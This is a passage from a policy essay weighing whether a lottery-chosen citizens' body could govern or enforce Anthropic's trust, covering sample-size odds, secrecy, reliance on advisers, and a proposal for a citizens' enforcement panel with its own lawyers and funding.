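The group would have to be large, though. Suppose 40% of the public holds a certain view. If five trustees were drawn at random, people with that view would form a majority about 32% of the time, so a minority view would often win by chance. With 99 trustees, they would form a majority about 2% of the time. But Anthropic could hardly show 99 people the most dangerous test results from its unreleased models and expect the results to stay secret. Ordinary citizens would also be more exposed to threats and bribes than a former central banker with security staff.

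Citizens chosen by lottery would also depend heavily on their advisers. Experienced trustees already struggle to judge a Risk Report, and a citizen who had served for three months would have to believe whoever explained it. Whoever chose the advisers might then have more influence than the members. A group that changed every year could also forget what the company had promised the previous group. A lottery would probably cover only one country, although Claude affects people in many others.

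Most of these problems would be smaller if the citizens enforced the trust instead of running it. The trust's terms could name a citizens' panel as the enforcer. The panel would have its own lawyers and examine once a year whether the trustees had followed the trust's purpose. If they had not, it could take them to court. It would not have to elect directors or read secret test results in the middle of a dispute, and neither the company nor its investors would control it. An enforcer has legal duties and must accept the authority of Delaware's courts, so the panel's members would need the support of an organisation with insurance and several years of funding that Anthropic could not take back.
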